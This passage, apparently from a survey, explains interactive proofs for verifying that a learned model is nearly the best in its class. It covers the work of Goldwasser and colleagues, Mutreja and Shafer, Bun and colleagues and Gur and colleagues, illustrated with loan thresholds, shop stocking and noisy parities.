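In the agnostic case, the verifier must also find out how large L(H) is. A prover can easily show that L(H) is small by presenting a good member of the class. But a seller with a poor model wants L(H) to look large, and proving this is harder because it means showing that every member of the class has a large loss.

The verifier may learn little about L(H) from its own examples. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so every predictor has a loss of 50%. The verifier has 500 examples, each at a different point in a set of 1,000 that the class shatters. Some member of the class then labels all 500 correctly, just as one would if L(H) were zero.

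Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover send a certificate of loss, which helps the verifier confirm that every model in the class has a loss of at least ℓ. They first explain the idea for threshold rules, which predict 1 if x is at least t and 0 otherwise.

### A certificate for thresholds

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of those who score below 0.5, 20% would repay, and of those who score 0.5 or more, 96% would. The best threshold is 0.5. It misclassifies the low scorers who would repay (10% of all applicants) and the high scorers who would default (2%), so its loss is 12%.

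The protocol then goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the threshold 0.5 and a certificate consisting of two scores, a = 0.3 and b = 0.45, and the number ℓ = 6%.
2. The verifier checks that a is at most b. From its own random examples, it estimates the loss of the proposed threshold, the share of applicants who score below a and repay, and the share who score at least b and default.
3. The verifier accepts if both shares are close to ℓ and the loss is at most about 2ℓ.

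Here the true values are 12%, 6% and 6%, so the verifier accepts. The first 6% share is 20% of the 30% of applicants who score below 0.3. The second is 80% of the 5% who score between 0.45 and 0.5, plus 4% of the 50% who score above 0.5. About 6,000 examples are enough to estimate all three values to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

The two shares set a minimum loss for every threshold t, including those the verifier never tested. If t is at least 0.3, the rule predicts default for everyone who scores below 0.3, so it misclassifies all the repayers in that group. If t is below 0.3, the rule predicts repayment for everyone who scores 0.45 or more, so it misclassifies all the defaulters in that group. Either way, its loss is at least 6%.

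An honest prover can always find such a certificate for half of the true minimum loss. The prover starts with a and b at the best threshold, where the two kinds of error are 10% and 2% in this example. Lowering a to 0.3 reduces the first share to 6%, and lowering b to 0.45 raises the second to 6%. There are always enough defaulters to do this without moving b below a, because defaulters must be at least as common as repayers just below the best threshold. Otherwise, a lower threshold would have been better.

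Certificates of this kind sometimes prove a lower bound of only half the best achievable loss. If 20% of the low scorers and 80% of the high scorers repay, the best threshold has a loss of 20%, but no choice of a and b proves a lower bound above 10%. The verifier therefore has to accept a loss of up to about 2ℓ, or it would reject some honest provers, so the protocol guarantees only that L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε.

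A dishonest prover can exploit this slack. In the original example, the largest ℓ that any certificate can prove is 8.4%, with a = b = 0.42. With this certificate, the prover could get the verifier to accept the threshold 0.55, which has a loss of 16.6%. It could not get the threshold 0.8 accepted, because a loss of 39.6% would require a certificate that proves an ℓ of nearly 20%. The guarantee is useless if L(H) is 25% or more, because a coin toss achieves a loss of 50%.

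The verifier does not save any data here, because learning a threshold takes about as many examples as checking the certificate.

### A different threshold in every town

Verification can take fewer examples than learning when a class has many thresholds. Suppose the bank operates in d towns and can set a different threshold in each. Goldwasser and colleagues call such rules multi-thresholds, and place the towns' score ranges side by side on the line from 0 to d. The class has VC dimension d, so learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

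The certificate now consists of d smaller ones, each with its own aᵢ, bᵢ and ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is measured as a share of all the bank's applicants. A town's threshold affects only that town, so the towns' minimum losses can be added together. If the certificate is correct, every multi-threshold has a loss of at least ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_d.

Estimating all 2d shares separately would take too many examples. With 1,000 towns of equal size, each like the one above, each share would be 0.006% of all applicants, so the verifier would need about 17,000 examples on average to see one applicant from a given group.

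Estimating the totals over all towns would take far fewer examples but would not be sound. Suppose everyone repays in half of the towns and everyone defaults in the others. Setting the right threshold in each town then gives a loss of zero. A dishonest prover could claim that applicants in every town repay or default at random, and set each aᵢ and bᵢ to the middle score. Over all towns, 25% of applicants score below the middle and repay, and 25% score above it and default, as the prover claims. The verifier would conclude that L(H) is at least 25%, and might accept a rule that approves everyone, which has a loss of 50%.

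The verifier can expose this lie only by comparing applicants from the same town, who always have the same outcome. With 1,000 equally large towns, 38 random examples give a better than even chance that two come from the same town. The number of examples needed grows only with the square root of the number of towns.

The actual protocol treats the certificate as a complete description of a distribution over 2d + 1 outcomes: two groups in each of the d towns, plus everyone else. The verifier runs an identity tester, an algorithm that decides whether samples come from a described distribution or from one far from it. The tester in the paper needs on the order of √n log n samples for n outcomes, so for fixed ε and δ the verifier needs on the order of √d log d examples.

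This saving requires the honest prover to use more data. The tester is only guaranteed to accept an extremely accurate description, so the prover has to measure every group very precisely. The number of examples the prover needs grows roughly as d³, while learning takes a number proportional to d.

### Could the verifier estimate the benchmark alone?

The verifier could instead use the prover only to find a predictor, and estimate L(H) from its own examples. Estimating L(H) this way is a form of property testing, in which an algorithm decides from samples alone whether a distribution has some property. For multi-thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even distinguishing a small L(H) from a large one takes at least on the order of d/log d examples.

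Their proof relies on the difficulty of counting how many different outcomes a distribution has. Suppose an island has at most 1,000 animal species, each making up at least 1/1,000 of the animals. A biologist wants to use random sightings to tell whether the island has at most 250 species or at least 750. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved that for d possible species, such a task takes at least on the order of d/log d sightings.

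The biologist could turn this into a question about loans by matching each species to a town and tossing a coin for each example:

- Heads: observe an animal, and record a low-scoring applicant who repaid in the town that matches its species.
- Tails: pick a town at random, and record a high-scoring applicant who defaulted there.

If a town's species is present, any threshold there is wrong about either the low scorers or the high scorers. The smaller of these errors misclassifies 1/2,000 of all examples. If the species is absent, the town has only defaulters, and rejecting everyone makes no errors. L(H) is therefore the number of species divided by 2,000, which is at most 12.5% on an island with 250 species or fewer and at least 37.5% on one with 750 or more. A method that could distinguish these losses using fewer examples would also solve the biologist's problem with fewer sightings.

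The weaker guarantee of 2L(H) + ε does not explain the verifier's saving either. For small ε, a learner that met this guarantee would find a predictor with a loss of about 25% or less in the first case, whereas every predictor in the class has a loss of at least 37.5% in the second. Measuring the predictor's loss would therefore tell the two cases apart, so the learner also needs at least on the order of d/log d examples.

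Later protocols remove the factor of two. The prover sends a description of the data, and the verifier checks that the description is accurate enough to judge every predictor in the class. The verifier can then compute the best achievable loss from the description without more examples. Mutreja and Shafer give such a protocol for unions of intervals, a larger class that includes multi-thresholds. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduces the number of examples slightly further, but assumes that the honest prover knows D exactly.

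The table compares these tasks for multi-thresholds. It treats ε and δ as fixed and ignores constant factors, so it shows only how the requirements scale.

| Task | Examples needed | With d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn, with loss at most L(H) + ε | d | 1,000,000 |
| Learn, with loss at most 2L(H) + ε | At least d/log d | 72,000 |
| Tell a small L(H) from a large one, without a prover | At least d/log d | 72,000 |
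| Verify, with loss at most 2L(H) + ε | √d log d | 14,000 |
| Verify, with loss at most L(H) + ε (Mutreja and Shafer) | √d | 1,000 |

The dependence on ε matters in practice. The original verifier's bound grows as 1/ε⁶, while the bound for learning grows as 1/ε². With ε = 10%, and again ignoring constants, the verifier's bound is lower than the bound for learning only when d is above about 60 billion. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that a better tester would reduce 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε². Mutreja and Shafer's bound grows as 1/ε^2.5, and at the same ε it is lower than the bound for learning once d is above 10.

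### Buying a model

The first application that Goldwasser and colleagues give is outsourced machine learning. Mutreja and Shafer suggest that companies could sell data collection and training together as a service, whose results the client could verify with only a small independent sample.

The model for sale in Shafer's example is 80% accurate. A certificate like the one for thresholds, if one existed for the model's class, could show that no model in the class is more than about 90% accurate, so the buyer might still be missing a much better one. A protocol without the factor of two could lower this limit to 81%, with ε = 1%.

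The buyer's sample has to come from the population on which the buyer will use the model. The proof then holds even if the seller trained the model on skewed data, because the verifier measures everything on the buyer's sample. But the proof compares the model only with others in the same class, so a seller could choose a weak class and validly prove that a mediocre model is nearly the best in it.

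### Checking a study without repeating it

The second application is to confirm scientific results with less new data than a full replication would need. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a replication usually checks whether one particular hypothesis is as accurate as the original study reported. That check needs on the order of 1/ε² examples and doesn't require a prover.

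"Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning" argues that many studies that report a finding also claim, at least implicitly, that no better explanation exists. Suppose a study finds that accordion players get a certain cancer more often than other people. Accordion players may simply be older, so the researchers have to show that playing the accordion predicts the cancer better than rules that give more weight to age. There can be many such alternative factors, so the class of competing rules can be large. Regression studies make a similar claim when they report the best formula of a certain type.

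Goldwasser and colleagues do not expect PAC verification to solve the wider problem of unreliable research. It does not address researchers' incentives, their statistical training, differences between data sources, or the failure to publish full data and methods. Some claims also do not fit the definition exactly. For example, checking a list of the 100 genetic variants most strongly associated with a disease is a similar problem, but not strictly PAC verification. They leave practical protocols for such studies to future work.

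"Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning" also suggests using PAC verification to check negative results, such as a claim that no variant on a particular chromosome is associated with a disease. The class would contain one rule per variant, which predicts the disease for everyone who carries that variant, plus a rule that always predicts the disease and a rule that never does. The prover would show that one of these last two rules is nearly the best in the class.

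This would not establish the claim if the samples were random people from the general population, as in their description. Suppose 1% of people have the disease, and a variant occurs in 10% of those who are ill and 1% of those who are healthy. Carriers are then about ten times as likely to be ill as other people. Despite this strong association, most carriers are healthy, so predicting the disease for carriers and no one else gives a loss of 1.89%, while always predicting "healthy" gives a loss of 1%. Sampling equal numbers of ill and healthy people would fix this, because predicting from the variant would then give a loss of 45.5%, compared with 50% for either constant rule.

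Verification could also save only a little data in this case. A class of 50,000 such rules has a VC dimension d of at most 15, because shattering 16 points takes 65,536 different rules. Mutreja and Shafer proved that every verifier using random examples needs at least on the order of √d examples, so verification could reduce the amount of data by a factor of at most about four, ignoring constants.

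## When is checking a learned model as costly as learning it?

For multi-thresholds, a verifier needs about √d examples, while a learner needs about d. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which a verifier needs almost as many examples as a learner, even with a prover's help. Mutreja and Shafer proved a lower bound of about √d for every class. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a verifier therefore needs between 100 and 10,000 examples when d = 10,000 and ε is fixed, depending on the class.

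### Stocking half a catalog

Suppose a shop has room for half the products in a catalog. Each customer asks for a product drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and the shop loses the sale if it doesn't stock that product. In PAC learning terms, each product is a point x, every label is 1, and each choice of stock is a rule that predicts 1 for the stocked products. The rule's loss is the share of sales the shop loses with that stock.

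Mutreja and Shafer consider a version of this problem in which the shop may choose any half of the catalog. With 20,000 products, the class of possible choices has VC dimension d = 10,000. Choosing well using only random requests takes on the order of d/ε² requests. With advice from an untrusted prover, about √d/ε² requests are enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

The class that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed has a much larger catalog of 2d² products, or 200 million for d = 10,000. The shop must also choose from a fixed list of halves, which the researchers generated at random. Any two halves on the list share at most three-quarters of their products. The VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, which for this list is on the order of d log d. For fixed ε, learning therefore takes at most on the order of d log d examples. Goldwasser and colleagues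 proved that a verifier who has to output a half from the list needs at least on the order of d examples.

### Hiding where the demand is

Suppose customers ask only for the products in f, one of the halves on the list, and ask for each of them equally often. Stocking f loses no sales, while stocking any other half on the list loses at least a quarter of them. A dishonest prover can claim that customers ask for all 200 million products equally often. If that were true, every half would lose exactly 50% of sales, so any half would be as good as the best.

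A verifier with 1,000 requests cannot refute this. The chance that some product appears twice is about 0.5% if the demand covers 100 million products and 0.25% if it covers 200 million. If none repeats, the verifier sees 1,000 different products, and many of the halves on the list contain all of them.

The proof turns this into a contradiction:

1. If demand really covers the whole catalog evenly, completeness requires the verifier to accept some half when it talks to the honest prover.
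2. If demand comes only from f, a dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program on requests that it made up by picking products from the whole catalog. The verifier's own requests look just as they would in the first case, so it again accepts some half, h.
3. Another half on the list, g, also contains every product the verifier saw. If the demand came from g instead, the verifier could see the same requests and messages, and would then output the same h.
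4. By soundness, h should lose at most a share ε of sales in both cases, so it must contain nearly all of f and nearly all of g. For ε below 1/8 this is impossible, because all three halves are the same size and f and g have at most three-quarters of their products in common.

The argument stops working once the verifier has enough requests to expect repeats. If demand comes from 100 million products, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 12,000 requests, which is close to d.

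This bound applies only to proper verification, in which the verifier's output must belong to the class. In improper verification, which drops this requirement, the prover could propose the rule "stock everything", which never loses a sale, and the verifier could confirm this with about 1/ε² examples. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the same approach works whenever some function gives the right label for every x, provided the prover can find and describe that function. A shop with limited space can't use such a rule, but someone who only wants accurate predictions might. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how many examples improper verification needs in general.

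### Why every class needs about √d examples

Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound covers both proper and improper verification. For every class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must handle all distributions needs at least (C√d − c)/ε² random examples, where C and c are constants. The bound holds even if the honest prover knows the distribution exactly.

The proof uses d equally common points that the class shatters, and two ways of labeling them. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so every predictor has a loss of 50%. In the second, each point has a hidden preferred label that appears more often than the other. With ε = 5%, the preferred label appears 70% of the time, so the best predictor in the class has a loss of 30%.

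A single example at a point doesn't help the verifier tell these cases apart, because it doesn't know which label would be more likely there. Two examples at the same point have the same label 50% of the time in the first case and 58% of the time in the second. With d = 10,000, a sample of 2,000 examples contains about 200 such pairs. About 100 of them agree in the first case and 116 in the second, with a standard deviation of 7, so this sample is roughly large enough to distinguish the cases. Learning the more likely label at each point well enough to come within five percentage points of the best loss would take about eight examples per point, or 80,000 in total.

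In general, m examples contain about m²/(2d) pairs, and detecting such a small excess of agreement takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs, so m must be on the order of √d/ε². Liam Paninski proved that no method can work with substantially fewer examples.

Mutreja and Shafer then show that any verification protocol can be used to tell the two cases apart:

1. Run the protocol with real examples for the verifier and made-up examples with coin-toss labels for the honest prover.
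2. If the verifier outputs a predictor, measure its loss on fewer than 3/ε² new examples.
3. Conclude that the points have preferred labels if the verifier rejected or the measured loss is clearly below 50%. Otherwise, conclude that the labels are coin tosses.

If the real labels are coin tosses, the made-up examples have the right distribution, so the verifier will probably accept, and any predictor it outputs has a loss of 50%. If the points have preferred labels, the prover is in effect lying about the data, so by soundness the verifier will probably either reject or output a predictor with a loss of at most 35%. These outcomes distinguish the two cases, so the verifier must use nearly as many examples as Paninski's theorem requires.

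The constants in the proof are C = 0.005 and c = 3, so the bound is positive only when d is above 360,000. The bound describes how the number of examples a verifier needs grows with d, but it does not guarantee that the verifier needs 100 examples when d = 10,000.

### Unions of intervals

Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for unions of intervals matches the lower bound's dependence on d. The rules in this class predict 1 inside d intervals on the line from 0 to 1, and 0 elsewhere. With d = 2, for example, a rule could flag blood pressure that is too low or too high. The VC dimension of this class is 2d, so learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples. The protocol goes as follows:

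1. The honest prover cuts the line into 12d/ε cells that each contain the same number of its examples. It sends the cells' boundaries and the share of each label in each cell.
2. The verifier checks that the reported cells have equal weight. It then reduces each of its own examples to a cell and a label, and runs an identity tester to compare them with the report.
3. If the tester accepts, the verifier computes which union of d intervals has the lowest loss according to the report, and outputs it.

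With d = 100 and ε = 10%, there are 12,000 cells. A union of 100 intervals has at most 200 endpoints, so its prediction is constant within all but at most 200 cells. Those cells contain at most 1/60 of the data, so reducing each example to its cell barely affects the loss of any rule. The tester rejects, with high probability, any report in which the probability of some event is off by more than 1/60. For an accepted report, the errors from the cells and the report together change the estimated loss of any rule in the class by at most five percentage points. The loss of the rule that looks best in the report is therefore within ten percentage points of the lowest loss in the class.

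The report covers 24d/ε combinations of a cell and a label, and the tester's sample size grows with the square root of that number. The verifier therefore needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. As with multi-thresholds, the honest prover needs far more examples than a learner does, here on the order of d²/ε⁴.

### Testing against limited distinguishers

The tester in this protocol looks for any difference between the report and the data, although the verifier only needs to know whether the report misstates the loss of some rule in the class. Bun and colleagues study this weaker kind of test in their July 2026 paper. They start with a class F of yes-or-no functions, called distinguishers, and define the fooling distance between two distributions P and Q as the largest value of

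|Pr[f(x) = 1 under P] − Pr[f(x) = 1 under Q]|

over all f in F. An identity tester against F receives a full description of a reference distribution and random samples from an unknown one. It must accept with high probability if the two are identical, and reject with high probability if their fooling distance is above ε.

In one example, the samples are medical records of patients with a certain disease, and the reference distribution is uniform over all combinations of yes-or-no features. The goal is to determine whether some small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among the patients. With 100 features, detecting every departure from uniformity would take on the order of 2^50 records, or about a quadrillion. Testing only against a class of distinguishers, such as these trees, with VC dimension d takes at most on the order of d/ε² records, because that many are enough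 to estimate the probability of every distinguisher in the class at once to within about ε.

Bun and colleagues apply this to PAC verification by turning each predictor h into a distinguisher that equals 1 on (x, y) when h(x) ≠ y, so the probability of a 1 is the loss of h. The prover sends a description of the data distribution and the best predictor for it. The verifier checks by computation alone that this predictor is the best for the described distribution, then tests the description against its own examples. If the fooling distance is at most ε/2, every predictor's loss is within ε/2 of its described value, so the prover's predictor has loss within ε of the best.

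They also show that a tester against the original class is enough, as long as it works for every reference distribution. If this tester uses m samples, the verifier needs about 2m examples, plus on the order of 1/ε² more to check how common each label is.

Bun and colleagues show the converse only for reference distributions with coin-toss labels, so they call the equivalence "mild". They turn a verification protocol into a tester by running the verifier with a simulated prover, an idea from Mutreja and Shafer.

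Combining the first direction with a tester from 2015 gives a protocol for unions of k intervals that needs on the order of √k/ε² examples, which matches the lower bound's dependence on both k and ε. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, this is a tenth as many examples as Mutreja and Shafer's protocol needs. Bun and colleagues do not limit the prover's work or the length of its messages, though they suspect that doubly efficient versions exist.

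They also give the first protocol for unions of k disjoint rectangles, such as rules that approve applicants with certain combinations of age and income ranges. The protocol relies on a 2024 tester, and for a fixed ε the number of examples grows as k^(6/7) logⁿ(k) in n dimensions. Cutting the plane into a grid would not reduce the number of examples needed. For the rectangles' edges to cross only a small share of the data, the grid needs on the order of k/ε rows and as many columns, so the square root of the number of cells is already on the order of k/ε.

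This saving is purely theoretical. In two dimensions, k^(6/7) log²(k) is smaller than k only when k exceeds about 10^24, even ignoring constants. The bound also grows as a power of 1/ε whose exponent rises doubly exponentially with the dimension.

### What makes a class cheap to verify?

The VC dimension alone does not determine how many examples a verifier needs. The two shops' hypothesis classes both have VC dimension d, up to a logarithmic factor, but one verifier needs about √d examples and the other about d.

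The difference comes from how detailed a description of the data must be to judge every rule in the class. The first shop's catalog has 2d products, and a tester can check a claim about all of them with about √(2d) samples. For unions of intervals, the verifier can merge infinitely many points into a number of cells proportional to d. The second shop has 2d² products, and the tester cannot merge any two of them because some half on the list contains one but not the other. Checking the full description therefore takes on the order of √(2d²) samples, about as many as learning takes.

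However, counting cells gives only an upper limit on the cost, as the result for rectangles shows. Bun and colleagues analyze another measure, Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class can fit random labels on m points drawn from a particular distribution. Unlike the VC dimension, it reflects how often each point occurs. Its value is r if the best-fitting rule gets a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the labels right on average. For example, if x takes only 100 values, all equally common, even a class that contains every possible rule fits only about 54% of 10,000 random labels, so r is about 0.08.

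Bun and colleagues use this measure to extend the lower bound to protocols where the honest prover only has to succeed when x follows one known distribution, but soundness must hold for every distribution. If r exceeds 4ε for some m that is at least a constant times 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples.

For identity testing, they prove a lower bound of the same form and an upper bound of about m samples for any m at which r is at most ε/16. Neither bound can be improved much in general, because unions of intervals need only about √m samples, while the class from Goldwasser and colleagues needs nearly m. Rademacher complexity therefore leaves the same quadratic gap between the upper and lower bounds as the VC dimension does.

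In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues asked for a quantity that determines how many samples verification needs, as the VC dimension does for learning. No known measure does this for all classes, and Bun and colleagues list an exact characterization of their testing problem as open. One difficulty is that a complete answer would have to cover the class of all yes-or-no functions. For that class, their problem becomes ordinary identity testing, where the number of samples needed depends in a subtle way on the reference distribution.

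## Can random examples suffice to check learning that needed chosen queries?

In the protocols so far, the prover had more random examples than the verifier. A prover may also be able to choose which inputs to have labeled. For example, a laboratory can choose a molecule, synthesize it and measure it, while its client may only have a file of past measurements. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a verifier with random examples can check a result that a learner needs such choices, called membership queries, to find. They showed that it can for a broad class of functions if the inputs are uniformly random.

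### Parities with noise

Let x be a string of n bits and T an unknown set of positions. The parity on T is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. With n = 3 and T = {1, 3}, the string 110 has parity 1 and the string 101 has parity 0.

Without noise, T is easy to find. Each labeled example gives a linear equation about which positions belong to T, and slightly more than n random examples usually determine T. But if 10% of the labels are wrong and n = 1,000, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is less than 1 in 10^45, and a single wrong equation can make the solution wrong. Cryptographers rely on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, which states that no efficient algorithm can find T from noisy random examples alone.

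The difficulty is computing time, not a shortage of data. The parities on n bits have VC dimension n, so on the order of n/ε² examples contain enough information to find a nearly optimal one. But the obvious way to find it is to compare all 2^n parities on those examples.

Membership queries make the problem easy, because a learner can use the self-correction method for linear functions. It picks a random string, flips the i-th bit, and asks for the labels of both strings. The correct labels differ exactly when position i belongs to T. Repeating this test with 51 random strings and taking the majority result is very reliable. For n = 1,000, about 100,000 queries find all of T with a probability above 99%. Repeating a query for the same string would not help, because each string's label is fixed in this setting, whether it is right or wrong.

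### Writing a function as a sum of parities

Real data may not come from a single noisy parity, but any function on n bits is a weighted sum of parities. To write it this way, replace the label 0 with +1 and the label 1 with −1, and let χ_T be the parity on T in this notation. The weights are called Fourier coefficients. For example, the majority vote of three bits is

½χ_{1} + ½χ_{2} + ½χ_{3} − ½χ_{1,2,3}.

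For the string 110, the four parities are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the sum is −½ − ½ + ½ − ½ = −1, which stands for the label 1.

A Fourier coefficient measures how well a parity predicts the function. It equals the share of strings on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. The majority agrees with the first bit on six of the eight strings, so the first bit's coefficient is 75% − 25% = ½. For any function with labels +1 and −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² coefficients can be heavy, meaning at least τ in absolute value.

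A verifier can estimate any one coefficient to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, from about 3,000 random examples. But there are 2^n coefficients, so it needs the prover to identify the heavy ones. If the prover lists extra sets, the verifier finds that their coefficients are small. The danger is that a dishonest prover leaves out a heavy coefficient.

### Hiding known answers among the questions

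To prevent omissions, the verifier finds the heavy coefficients itself using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a 1989 method that relies on membership queries. It has the prover answer the queries and checks some of the answers against its own examples. In the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, strings are added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, and each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier takes m random labeled examples, picks one of the n positions at random, and flips the bit in that position in every example.
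2. It forms the set H of all sums of these altered strings, and sends the prover a random basis of H, which is a smallest set of strings that generates the same sums.
3. For every string in H and every position, the prover flips the bit in that position and reports the label of the result.
4. Flipping the chosen bit again restores the verifier's original examples, so they are among the strings that the prover has labeled. The verifier rejects if any of these labels differs from the one it already has.
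5. Otherwise, the verifier uses the prover's labels to compute a list of sets that may have heavy coefficients.

The prover cannot tell which labels the verifier already has. A uniformly random string with one bit flipped is still uniformly random, so H has the same distribution whichever bit the verifier flipped. The random basis also hides which strings in H came from examples, since every nonzero string in H is equally likely to be one of them.

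Suppose the prover lies about a share q of the strings for one particular position. The verifier picks that position with probability 1/n. If it does, each of its examples is a string the prover lied about with probability about q. The verifier therefore catches the prover with probability at least about q/n per round. If the prover lies about a share q of the strings for every position, this probability is at least about q.

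### Recovering the heavy coefficients

Suppose the function agrees with the parity on T for 75% of all strings, so that this parity's coefficient is ½. Adding the parity's values on the m basis strings gives its value on every string in H. The verifier doesn't have these basis values, so it tries all 2^m combinations, one of which must be right.

With the right combination, the verifier can test whether position i is in T. For each x in H, it flips the i-th bit and compares the prover's label for the flipped string with the parity of x. If the label matches the parity of the flipped string, it differs from the parity of x exactly when i is in T. The verifier takes a majority vote over the strings in H.

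The simpler method above compares two noisy labels, which could double the error rate from 25% to 50% and make the vote useless. Here, only one of the two values can be wrong. The function disagrees with the parity on 25% of strings, so even if the prover lies about another 12.5%, 62.5% of the votes are still correct on average.

The protocol tolerates lies about up to a fraction τ/4 of the strings for each position, or 12.5% when τ = ½. If the prover stays within this limit in a round, the verifier finds all the heavy coefficients with probability at least 1/2, unless it rejects. If the prover exceeds the limit, the verifier catches it in that round with probability at least τ/(4n). The verifier runs about (4n/τ) log(1/δ) rounds and combines the resulting lists of coefficients. If the prover exceeds the limit in most rounds, the verifier almost certainly catches it. Otherwise, the prover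 stays within the limit in enough rounds that each heavy coefficient almost certainly appears in at least one list.

The verifier then uses new random examples to estimate the coefficient of every set on the combined list, and outputs the sum of the parities weighted by these estimates. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with τ = ε/(4t), the average squared error of this predictor is within ε of the best for any function with at most t nonzero coefficients. The predictor may have more than t terms, and it outputs a number rather than a label.

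Both parties run in polynomial time, but the polynomials are large. With n = 1,000, τ = ½ and δ = 1%, the formulas give about 53,000 rounds of 20 examples each, or about 1.1 million in total. The prover would have to supply about 56 trillion labels. This verifier may well use more examples than a learner with unlimited computing time would need, but it avoids a search believed to be infeasible.

### Delegating queries in general

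The same trick works with other learning algorithms. In the simplest form of query delegation, the verifier has many unlabeled inputs and a few labeled ones. It mixes them, asks the prover to label them all, and checks the labels it already knows. If the prover mislabels more than 1% of the inputs, a verifier with 300 hidden labeled examples will catch it with about 95% probability. If the prover mislabels fewer, the wrong labels change the measured loss of any predictor by at most one percentage point, so the verifier can safely learn from them all.

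The verifier needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labels in advance, whatever the VC dimension d. Learning with d = 10,000 and ε = 5% takes on the order of 4 million labels. The verifier's label count does not contradict the lower bound of about √d, because the proof of that bound uses data where the same input can have different labels at different times. Query delegation assumes each input has one fixed label, which the honest prover can look up.

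Simple delegation saves labels but not computation, because the verifier still has to do the learning. It does not help with noisy parities, because finding T from random strings would be infeasible however many correct labels were reported. The Goldreich–Levin queries help because they are related to one another.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives general conditions under which a verifier can replace its queries with random examples. In the original protocol, the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it with q queries. The verifier must choose all the queries before seeing any answers, and each query, taken by itself, must have the same distribution as a random example. The verifier must also be able to put a given example in a random position among the queries and generate the other queries to fit it.

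The verifier then sends the prover the whole set, including the example whose label the verifier knows. If the prover lies about one answer, the verifier catches it with probability 1/q. Repeating this on the order of q log(1/δ) times makes cheating ineffective, and each repetition uses one random example. Gur and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to queries that depend on earlier answers.

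### Finding the largest coefficients with fewer examples

The number of examples in the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol grows with n. Gur and colleagues removed this dependence. Their verifier finds the t largest coefficients, up to an error of ε, using a number of random examples polynomial in t and 1/ε. Without a prover, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm needs a number of membership queries that grows with n. Their verifier's running time still depends on n because it has to read the strings.

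The prover sends a list of the t sets that supposedly have the largest coefficients. To check for omissions, the verifier randomly divides all 2^n sets into groups, without writing out the sets. It picks s random strings and puts two sets in the same group if their parities agree on all s strings. With 100 heavy coefficients and s = 20, there are about a million groups, and the chance that any two heavy coefficients share one is below 0.5%.

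The verifier then estimates the largest coefficient in each group by adding up the fourth powers of the group's coefficients and taking the fourth root. Suppose a group contains one coefficient of 0.5 and 100 of 0.05. The fourth root of the sum of fourth powers is 0.501, while the square root of the sum of squares is 0.71, which is far too high.

The verifier can estimate this sum without knowing which sets are in the group, because it equals the average of a product of four strings' labels, up to a known sign. Three of the strings are random, and the fourth is the sum of those three plus a random combination of the s strings. Each of the four is uniformly random by itself, so the verifier can delegate these queries too. If a group has a large coefficient but contains none of the sets on the prover's list, the list is incomplete.

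### Circuits and juntas

Gur and colleagues also gave a protocol for polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and parity gates. Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova had shown how to learn this class with membership queries in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. Learning it from random examples alone is a long-standing open problem, even when some circuit in the class fits the data perfectly. In the agnostic case, a method that used only random examples would also solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time, because a single gate can compute a parity.

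If the prover can make queries, the verifier needs only random examples, and both run in quasi-polynomial time. The guarantee is weak, however, because the predictor's loss can exceed that of the best circuit by a factor that grows as a power of log n. For circuits of depth 2, the power in the theorem is 40, so with n = 1,000 the factor is about 10^40, ignoring constants. At that size, the guarantee is useful only if some circuit fits the data almost perfectly. Gur and colleagues ask whether a protocol could instead guarantee a loss within ε of the best.

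Gur and colleagues' protocol for juntas does achieve this. A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits, such as a trait determined by 5 unknown markers out of 1,000. The learner they use as the honest prover needs up to about (k2^k/ε²) log n random examples, while the verifier needs 2^k times a polynomial in k and 1/ε, regardless of n. The saving in examples is modest, since log n only doubles when n goes from a thousand to a million, and the polynomial could outweigh it. The verifier also avoids the search for the relevant bits, which in the marker example could be any of about 8 trillion sets of 5.

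This protocol relies on a tester that uses a few queries to estimate how well the best junta fits the data, without finding that junta. The verifier delegates the tester's queries to the prover, then compares the estimate with the measured loss of the prover's junta.

The honest provers in these protocols are about as efficient as known learning algorithms. Gur and colleagues show that the problem becomes trivial if the prover doesn't have to be efficient. The prover can then search the whole class for the predictor that best fits a set of labeled inputs, and use an older proof system to prove that it searched correctly. For any class of yes-or-no functions and any distribution of inputs, the verifier then needs only on the order of 1/ε labeled examples, as long as each input has a fixed label.

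### Checking a quantum learner

*Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) studies a prover with a quantum computer and a verifier with an ordinary computer and ordinary data. The prover receives its data as quantum states, each of which combines all the inputs with their labels. Measuring such a state gives one random example. If the prover applies a simple operation before measuring, it instead gets a random set T half the time, and it can tell when this has worked. When it works, the probability of getting a particular T is almost exactly the square of T's Fourier coefficient, so sets with heavy coefficients turn up often.

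The prover must list every set whose coefficient is not negligible. The verifier estimates these coefficients from random examples and adds up their squares. It must know roughly what the total should be. For example, if the labels follow a parity but each is flipped independently with probability 0.1, that parity's coefficient is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and all the others are zero, so the total should be 0.64. If the prover leaves out the true parity, the verifier finds a total near zero and rejects.

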